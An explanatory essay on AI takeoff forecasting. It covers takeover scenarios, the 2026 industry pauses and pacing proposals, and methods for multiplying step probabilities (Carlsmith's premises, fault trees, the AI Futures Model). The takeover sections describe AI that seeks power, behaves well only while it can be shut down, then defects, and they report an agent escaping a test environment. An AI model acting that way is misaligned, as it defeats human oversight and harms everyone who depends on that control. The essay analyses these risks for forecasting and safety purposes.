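| "Soft takeoff" with a decisive lead | Gradual | One project's | Not in the time available | The leading project's AI defeats both people and rival AI |

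Yudkowsky and Bostrom told the older "brain in a box" story. Andrew Critch wrote the "flash economy" and "production web" scenarios. Christiano wrote the two parts of *What failure looks like* and the "alignment failure story", and Kokotajlo argued for the last scenario.

Taking power is harder in the fast scenarios, because a single AI with few resources has to defeat everybody and so must be extraordinarily capable. In most of the gradual scenarios, companies and governments have already given AI control of factories, weapons and infrastructure because it is useful, so a much weaker AI could take over. But this requires people to keep deploying AI for years, often after accidents have shown that something is wrong. The gradual scenarios therefore depend on commercial or military competition so strong that nobody stops. The "brain in a box" scenario hardly depends on such competition, since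 the AI takes over before anyone can react.

A gradual takeoff may be most dangerous if alignment is moderately difficult. If developers can always correct AI's faults, people stay in control. If they never can, there will be many accidents while AI is still weak, and people may refuse to go further. The worst case could be AI that developers can correct only until it becomes much more capable, because each successful repair gives people a reason to trust it with more, and the repairs stop working when AI already runs a great deal.

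### Losing control without an explosion

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with a scenario in which people lose control to AI gradually, with no single moment at which it happens. They train AI to pursue things they can measure, such as the number of crimes that victims report or the profits a company declares. AI becomes very good at improving these numbers without necessarily preventing crime or creating wealth. For years the results look good. As AI takes over policing, management and logistics, people gradually lose the ability to notice the gap between the numbers and what they wanted, or to do anything about it. Humanity may survive in this scenario.

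The second part is more violent. Training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, because influence helps with almost any goal. They behave well while people can still shut them down. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, the failures spread, and AI systems that had been cooperating no longer have to.

The later paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even less needs to go wrong. People as a whole could lose their influence while every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. The paper points out that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, a government that ignores its citizens loses much less than it would today. An institution that insists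 on keeping people in charge may also fall behind its competitors.

One reply is that people would keep their property and votes, and that AI advisers loyal to them would warn them about what was happening. That might be enough in a country whose citizens act on the warning early. But law and voting depend on institutions, and if those institutions no longer need the public's cooperation, a warning may come too late to help.

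None of these three stories requires a software intelligence explosion. Even if returns to research were poor and chips were scarce, AI could still come to do most of the world's work over a few decades. Slow adoption would delay the outcome but not rule it out. The stories depend on AI automating far more than research, and on people failing to change course over a long period.

### Would anyone stop it?

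Countries have held back with some dangerous technologies and not with others. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have had the chance. But countries went on burning more coal and oil for decades after scientists warned about the climate. AI resembles fossil fuels in that its profits come early and much of the harm might fall on other people. A frightening accident with an obvious cause would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

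The events of 2026 are more direct evidence. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Pacing means choosing to develop AI more slowly than is possible, without necessarily stopping. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

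Anthropic then delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights, and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

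These decisions are evidence against any forecast that assumes companies will never slow down, but they are much weaker evidence about whether companies will slow down enough. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods.

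Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how a waiting period would affect two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated how much it would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
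|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

In Ord's terms, the rule is meant to lengthen the generation time. The delay accumulates over several rounds, so the total is longer than a single wait. It isn't much longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

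Limiting the computing power used for research on new capabilities would do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping this research at 15 percent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In the paper's example, a company that now uses 64 percent of its computing power for such research would move most of that share to serving customers and to safety work.

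The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and Larsen and Dean published their estimate with the project. If computing power for experiments matters more than that model assumes, a cap would cause a longer delay.

How much delay is enough depends on alignment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Anthropic's voluntary measures don't provide enough delay by either standard.

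### Obstacles to a coordinated pause

A company that acts alone gives up part of its lead, so most proposals depend on coordination. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day Amodei announced the delay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

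Proposals for pacing AI generally lack detail. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to attempt pacing soon but says nobody knows what it means in practice. Larsen and Dean's cap is unusually concrete, but even they find it hard to define capabilities research, because much safety work also makes AI more capable.

Verification is difficult for similar reasons. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, classify it and let an independent auditor check the totals. Without such records, a company could follow the rules on some of its chips and hide what it did with the rest. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks, nearly the same access as employees. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can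 impose serious penalties. Amodei himself says that some useful forms of coordination among companies face legal obstacles and will need government support.

The hardest obstacle to a slowdown is China, which Amodei estimates is 6 to 12 months behind the United States. Lifland argues that a slowdown of many years would use up this lead and so requires an international agreement. Parrack is more optimistic about a shorter slowdown. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI is equally good. The American company could therefore give up part of its lead and still keep pace using only a fraction of its chips. His argument is weaker if export controls fail, or if China pools its chips and American companies don't.

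A slowdown in America would also slow China somewhat. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal the methods behind them, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

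There may be little time to negotiate any of this. In a September white paper, Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, among others, warned that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they called for ways to pause AI research, while accepting that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. If they are right about the speed, a government that waits for proof of an explosion will probably act too late.

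### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The gap between a forecast that assumes no slowdown and an unconditional forecast depends partly on what prompts people to intervene. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes, and that there is a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this. If a slowdown is equally likely whether progress is fast or not, the AI's probability of arriving in 2027 is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent.

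But people are more likely to intervene when progress alarms them. In the extreme case, a slowdown happens only if the AI would otherwise have arrived in 2027. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30 percent, but a slowdown now prevents half of the 2027 arrivals, so the probability that the AI arrives that year drops to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent.

In that case, "assuming no slowdown" can refer to two different numbers. The chance that the AI would arrive if nobody were going to intervene is 60 percent. The chance that it arrives given that nobody does intervene is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43 percent, because the absence of a slowdown suggests that progress was not alarming. The chain rule uses the 43 percent. Forecasters who set slowdowns aside probably mean something closer to the 60 percent, and multiplying that by the 70 percent chance of no slowdown would give 42 percent, although the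 chance that the AI arrives without a slowdown is 30 percent.

The length of a slowdown matters as well as its probability. A 60-day waiting period might move the Superhuman AI Researcher from November 2027 to January 2028. A 2027 forecast would then be wrong, although the world would have gained only two months to prepare.

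## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

Choosing the conditional probabilities in a chain is harder than multiplying them, because a mistake that looks minor in one step becomes serious when the forecaster repeats it in five or ten.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is about whether AI will take power from people, not how fast it will improve. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI would take power from people and so cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's long-term future can be. He considered only AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand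 how gaining power over people would affect those plans. They appear in the table as "planning AI".

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Range among reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build planning AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 10% to over 99% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 20% to 100% |
| It is much harder to build planning AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build a kind that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 90% |
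| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Under 1% to 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 100% |

(The last range leaves out one reviewer who may have misread the premise.)

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5 percent, which he raised to above 10 percent in May 2022. He never treated the figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

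Twelve reviewers published their own numbers, and half of them gave totals of 2 percent or less. The lowest was Thorstad's, at 0.00002 percent. The highest, at least 77 percent, came from *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Later, 21 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, put the total at 1 percent.

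The breakdown shows where people disagree. Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. He gave 0.1 percent to the premise that safe planning AI would be hard to build and 0.5 percent to the premise that humanity would permanently lose power. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for each, his total would have been about 0.7 percent.

### Ten steps to less than 1 percent

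*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain of steps and reaches a much lower probability, under 1 percent, for a different event. It estimates the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour will be in large-scale use by 2043. The paper was written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of human-level AI by that date between 10 and 45 percent.

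| Step, given the others | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
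| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. The 16 percent estimate for running cost matters most, and it now looks like the worst of the ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the human brain as their main guide to how much computing power AI would need, and put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. They thought hardware had to become about 100,000 times more cost-efficient to reach that, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement in 15 years. But Davidson and Houlden's estimate that the brain does 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood works out at about 10^15 a second, which is roughly 100,000 times lower and would close the whole gap. Neither estimate shows how much computing power AI needs, but 16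 percent is too low unless the higher one is a good guide. Software has also made AI cheaper to run. At the 3.2-fold yearly gain in Tadepalli's data, software alone cuts the cost a hundredfold in four years.

The estimates for the first two steps also look too pessimistic for work done on a computer. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and it learns its skills in training runs that last months rather than the years a person would need. Lifland and colleagues think AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. It is too early to say the same about physical work. Robot production is still small, and regulation or war could still derail development in the remaining 17 years.

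Even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would multiply to only about 10 percent, far below current forecasts such as Erdil's, which gives even odds of full automation by 2040. He may be too optimistic, or the definitions may differ, but a gap this large is a reason to check how the remaining steps fit together.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this criticism. They wrote that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", since the steps have to average about 79 percent for the product to reach even 10 percent. They argued that they had avoided the two obvious mistakes of overlooking other routes and using probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps.

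### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for breaking an outcome into many stages, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying the probabilities until the outcome looks very unlikely. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2 percent.

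One surprising result can't show that a 2 percent forecast was wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low number might have been reasonable at the time. His better evidence comes from the following March, when Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put the chance at 74 percent.

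The name "multiple stage fallacy" has drawn criticism because it suggests that breaking a question into stages is itself a mistake. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method by pointing out that businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many customers will get through each stage of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure how many customers they lose at each stage, which nobody can do for a chain of events that has never happened, so mistakes in the individual numbers are harder to find.

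### Treating linked steps as independent

Suppose a chain has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent.

Now suppose that each step has a 95 percent chance in half of all possible worlds and a 45 percent chance in the other half, and we don't know which kind of world we live in. Any one step on its own still has a 70 percent chance, the average of 95 and 45. But all five steps succeed 77 percent of the time in the favourable worlds and 2 percent of the time in the others, which averages to 40 percent.

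| Step | If independent | Product so far | If linked, given earlier successes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 49% | 79% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 34% | 86% | 47% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 90% | 43% |
| 5 | 70% | 17% | 93% | 40% |

Each successful step makes it more likely that we live in a favourable world, which raises the chance that the next step succeeds. After four successes, the probability that we live in a favourable world has risen from 50 to 95 percent. A forecaster who ignores this and uses 70 percent for every step gets an overall probability less than half the correct one.

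Several of the steps in a takeoff are linked like this. If AI turns out to be very good at choosing experiments, the automation, returns and compute steps all become more likely, because companies will find it easier to automate research, each advance will bring larger gains, and a shortage of chips will matter less.

A link between steps can also lower the total probability, for example if rapid progress alarms governments into intervening. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for this by raising their estimates of the risks of war and regulation in worlds where AI is close to transforming the economy.

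The same problem affects estimates of safety. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Someone who knew nothing about four such layers might give each a 50 percent chance of failing and multiply these to get a risk of about 6 percent. Grossi argues that this person should put the risk higher because of how the layers are related.

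In the worked example, the chance of success is either 77 percent or 2 percent, so the average of 40 percent isn't the chance in any possible world. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that averages are misleading when forecasters are unsure of conditional probabilities by several orders of magnitude. It concludes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably below 3 percent, and that a few very dangerous possibilities pull the average up. This is useful if people can find out which kind of world they live in before they act, but if they have to decide first, they should still use the average.

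### Failing to update on the earlier steps

Even a forecaster who knows that each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps may not adjust it enough. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver estimated Trump's chance of winning delegates in the spring of 2016, he pictured Trump as he was in August 2015. Silver should have pictured a candidate who had already won several contests that Silver expected him to lose, and who was therefore stronger than Silver had thought.

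Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how hard this is. All his numbers were conditional, and they gave only about a 3 percent chance that someone would be frozen well and stay frozen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what the world would be like if that happened. Perhaps cryonics would have become popular and successful, which would make somebody much more likely to develop a way to revive people. A forecaster would have to reconsider nearly every later step given that explanation. Kaufman says he tried to do this, for example by assuming that computers would be very cheap by the time anyone could simulate a frozen brain. He agrees that it is difficult, and that the difficulty is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

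Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain probably has this problem too. They thought making enough chips would be easy if AI needed little computing power and nearly impossible if it needed a great deal. By their own figures, better hardware alone would not bring the running cost below $25 an hour, so AI would also have to need far less computing power than they attributed to the brain. If the cost step succeeds, then, the production step should be fairly easy. They say they raised the production step's probability substantially for reasons like this, but they still gave it only 46 percent.

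Soares raised a similar objection to Carlsmith's fifth premise. He thinks few AI systems would be powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to defeat humanity, so if the fourth premise holds, the fifth probably does too. Carlsmith replied that he had been considering a higher probability for that reason. He was more hopeful than Soares that a disaster would make people act, and cited the reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares cited the pandemic, which he did not expect to lead to a worldwide ban on dangerous virus research.

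### Splitting one step into many

Dividing a step into parts should never change its probability. Suppose automation has a 70 percent chance, and a forecaster divides it into writing code, choosing experiments and running whole projects. The three conditional probabilities must multiply to 70 percent, so if they are equal, each is about 89 percent. A forecaster who instead gives each part 70 percent gets only 34 percent for automation.

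People do this because very high probabilities feel overconfident. The markets' 74 percent for Trump implied something like 90 percent for one of his remaining stages and 80 percent for the other. A single forecaster who gave those numbers might have sounded reckless. Soares argues that people trying to look "reasonably uncertain" move their estimate for each step towards 50 percent, which moves the estimate for a chain of n steps towards 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's method had largely determined it.

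Carlsmith had already tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. That is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares's numbers are a better test. He got 77 percent with three premises and about 69 percent with six, so the extra steps lowered his total by only 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. Most of that gap comes from their different beliefs about AI, especially about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would recover from early failures.

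Kaufman found a clearer case in his own cryonics estimate. The first version had so many categories for unforeseen problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version.

The right number of steps depends on the argument. Carlsmith thinks several are needed, for example, to predict that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He also thinks a good breakdown should state any common cause of the steps as a separate premise. In Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. Silver could then have estimated Trump's chances if the premise was true and if it was false.

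### Leaving out other routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one route to an outcome, which could also happen by another route. One of Silver's six stages was a fight at the party convention, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.

Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for the same reason. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He added only a percentage point or two for such cases, because he thought most plausible disasters would satisfy all six premises. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65 percent, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44 percent.

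There is a similar gap in the superforecasters' numbers. Their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, a fifth of their median for the whole. The forecasters may still have been consistent, since the product of several medians can differ from the median of the products. For the same reason, multiplying a group's average answers doesn't reliably give the group's forecast.

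Soares also objects that Carlsmith's breakdown requires every premise to be true for catastrophe, so one false premise is enough for people to survive. He thinks survival also requires several things to go right together, such as having at least 20 years to prepare, alignment being fairly easy, and researchers working on it seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these three conditions, the chance of survival would be only 22.5 percent.

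Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that people might survive without all three, since a competent research community might need less than 20 years, for example. Participants in a discussion reported in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism. They recommended balancing it with a structure biased towards pessimism rather than replacing it with one. A forecaster can do this by writing out one chain of steps to catastrophe and another to survival, then checking whether the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100 percent. If they don't, at least one chain contains a wrong number or a step that isn't necessary.

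### When more detail makes a story seem likelier

People can also make the opposite mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first can't be more likely than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

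Professional forecasters have also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the combination easier to believe.

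A reader may find a detailed takeoff scenario such as *AI 2027* more believable than the bare claim that AI will take over by 2030, because the scenario explains why each event leads to the next. Yet each added detail, such as a theft or a committee vote, makes the exact story less likely. The details are still useful if they reveal a route that the reader had overlooked, since that justifies a higher probability for the general outcome.

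A forecaster may overestimate the probability of an outcome after reading a story about it, and underestimate it after multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps. Making both kinds of estimate is therefore a useful check.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to analyse failures with several possible causes. A fault tree starts with the failure and works backwards. At an "and" gate, every event below has to happen, so the engineer multiplies their conditional probabilities. At an "or" gate, any one event is enough. If those events are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each doesn't happen.

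A tree can combine the software-only and gradual views of takeoff. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that AI automates AI research by some date. If it does, there is a 25 percent chance that software alone then leads to superintelligence within the period. If software isn't enough, there is a 50 percent chance that new chips and investment lead there instead. The total is

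0.7 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

The software-only chain would give just 0.7 × 0.25, or about 18 percent. Refuting it completely would not rule out the other route.

In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied fault trees to a superintelligence catastrophe. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites their work in its review of methods from other industries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also examines catastrophic risk one pathway at a time.

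Adding routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as adding steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes with a 20 percent chance each would give an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten required AI to automate research, and that had a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds could not exceed 30 percent. The example above avoids this mistake by including automation once, before the routes divide.

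Trees also make it easy to forget whatever isn't on them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" much less than they should have. A forecast about AI therefore needs an explicit allowance for unlisted routes, and that allowance will probably be too small.

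### Checking a chain

A forecaster can look for all these mistakes in an hour or so:

1. Define the outcome and its date, and estimate its probability directly before breaking it down.
2. For each step, imagine that the earlier ones have happened, write down the likeliest reason why, and only then choose a number.
3. Combine the steps into two or three larger ones and estimate those afresh. If the total changes a lot, find the step responsible.
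4. Write a chain for the opposite outcome and check that the two probabilities add up to 100 percent.
5. List other routes to the outcome, put any condition they share before the point where they divide, and leave something for routes nobody has thought of.
6. Change each number to the highest and lowest values that seem reasonable, and report the range of totals along with the step that moves the total most.

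## Simulating the whole chain and updating it on evidence

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a single number for the whole chain. A simulation can also give dates, and it accounts for how the steps depend on each other. The forecaster chooses a range of plausible values for each uncertain quantity. A computer then draws one value from each range, works out what would follow from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. If superintelligence arrives before 2035 in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecast probability of its arriving by then is 40 percent.

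A small model that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 is a convenient example. It forecasts the Automated Coder from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The model assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is U today, the gain doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of R, then the wait is

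d × log₂[(R − 1) / (U − 1)] months.

The top row of the table has Kokotajlo's central estimates. The others are made-up draws of the kind a simulation would produce.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 3 | 3.5 months | 15 | 10 months | June 2027 |
| 1.5 | 7 months | 30 | 41 months | January 2030 |

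In a larger simulation, one randomly drawn value, such as AI's skill at choosing experiments, can affect several steps, so the forecaster doesn't have to work out by hand how success at one step changes the odds at the next. But the result still depends on the ranges people enter, and running the simulation more times doesn't make those ranges more accurate.

### The AI Futures Model's three stages

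The AI Futures Project built a much larger simulation, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It has three stages.

**Automating coding.** The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and extends the trend to the length that the forecasters think corresponds to an Automated Coder. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

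**Automating research judgement.** The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Faster coding helps less and less at this stage because a shortage of computing power limits experiments. The length of the stage depends mostly on how good AI's research taste is when AI takes over coding and how quickly that taste improves.

Once AI does all the research, the model compares how fast its research taste improves with how fast ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, better taste alone isn't enough to make the doublings of research speed come faster, and each one takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of runs, the doublings do get faster. New chips also keep arriving, so AI can still reach superintelligence in runs where better taste alone would not have been enough.

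The project says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

| Stage | Inputs with data behind them | Inputs that are mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Past growth in chips, staff and time horizons | The time horizon an Automated Coder needs; whether doublings get easier |
| Automating research judgement | How fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures | How good AI's taste is at the start; how much a shortage of chips slows research |
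| The explosion | Past gains in software efficiency | Whether taste keeps improving at the same rate beyond the best humans |

Even the measured inputs are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's tasks may also be unlike ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google 80 percent of the time. The extrapolated lengths are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam finds that this ratio is growing, which would mean that the trend is too steep. A constant ratio would matter little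 for a forecast of when the trend reaches a given point, because the forecasters could require a longer time horizon to compensate.

The forecasters also adjust the simulation's output, so their final forecasts include their own judgment. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and data shortages. He raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of that milestone from 43 to 60 percent, because the model leaves out AI's help with chipmaking and the rest of the economy.

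### One input that moves the date by 21 years

The shape of the time horizon trend has drawn the most criticism. In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, examined the models behind *AI 2027*. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, whatever the starting time horizon. If the first doubling takes five months, an AI that can do one-hour tasks reaches 2,000-hour tasks in 34 months, and an AI that can do only one-second tasks gets there just 11 months later. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and little on AI's present ability. titotal argued that there was too little evidence for this shape. Lifland agreed that the model was flawed but defended it as the least bad one available.

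The December 2025 model corrected several other problems and, with median inputs, put the arrival of a superhuman coder about five years later than the old model had. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had a software bug that inflated this estimate, and it also ignored the rising difficulty of research. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of the time horizon trend each added about a year.

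The new model still allowed the time horizon to grow faster and faster. A single input, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Kwa's February 2026 METR note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, pointed out that changing this input could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to settle the right value. Kokotajlo had found a smaller effect of the same kind when he replaced the accelerating trend with a steady exponential one, which pushed his date five years later, to 2034.

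The median date alone doesn't show that one disputed choice accounts for so much of the spread. Large simulations often have this weakness. The AI Futures Model, for example, has 33 parameters, and someone who disagrees with its result has to work out which of them is responsible.

### METR's simpler model

Kwa's own model has eight parameters. It uses the growth equation for software efficiency and adds the assumption that when AI does a share f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so human labour counts for 1 / (1 − f) times as much. Human labour therefore counts for twice as much when AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much when AI does 99 percent. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100 percent.

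Kwa's model is also cautious in that it leaves out any separate gain from superhuman research taste and assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. Even so, the median date at which AI does 99 percent of AI research is in 2032. In most runs, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The model doesn't forecast what happens after that.

The uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so the gain is f / (1 − f). On the S-shaped curve, the gain grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. The August uplift model makes the same assumption. In METR's model, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at first (5-fold from software and 2.6-fold from chips), so the gain doubles every 5 to 14 months across Kwa's range of inputs. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 months is at the fast end, which explains much of the gap between his dates and Kwa's. However, Kokotajlo's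 figure covers only coding.

The two inputs that matter most in Kwa's model are how quickly better AI leads to more automation and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The relative importance of labour and computing power matters a lot for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips, but it hardly affects the date here because the model assumes that the stock keeps growing too.

Forecasters usually test a model by checking whether it would have predicted the past. Kwa thinks this isn't possible here, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The events of 2026 are therefore the first real test, and the result depends on which estimate of the labour uplift is right. Suppose the uplift was 2 in January, the top of Kwa's range. If it reached Cotra's figure of 10 by October, the gain over unaided labour (the uplift minus 1) grew ninefold. Even with the most favourable inputs, that growth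 would require 27 times as much effective compute in Kwa's model, and the model's starting pace provides only about 7 times as much. If the uplift reached only 2.5 by mid-year, as Kwa estimated from code output, his model did well.

### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project has published a revised forecast every few months.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main changes |
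|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Forecasts from uplift and revenue added to those from time horizons |

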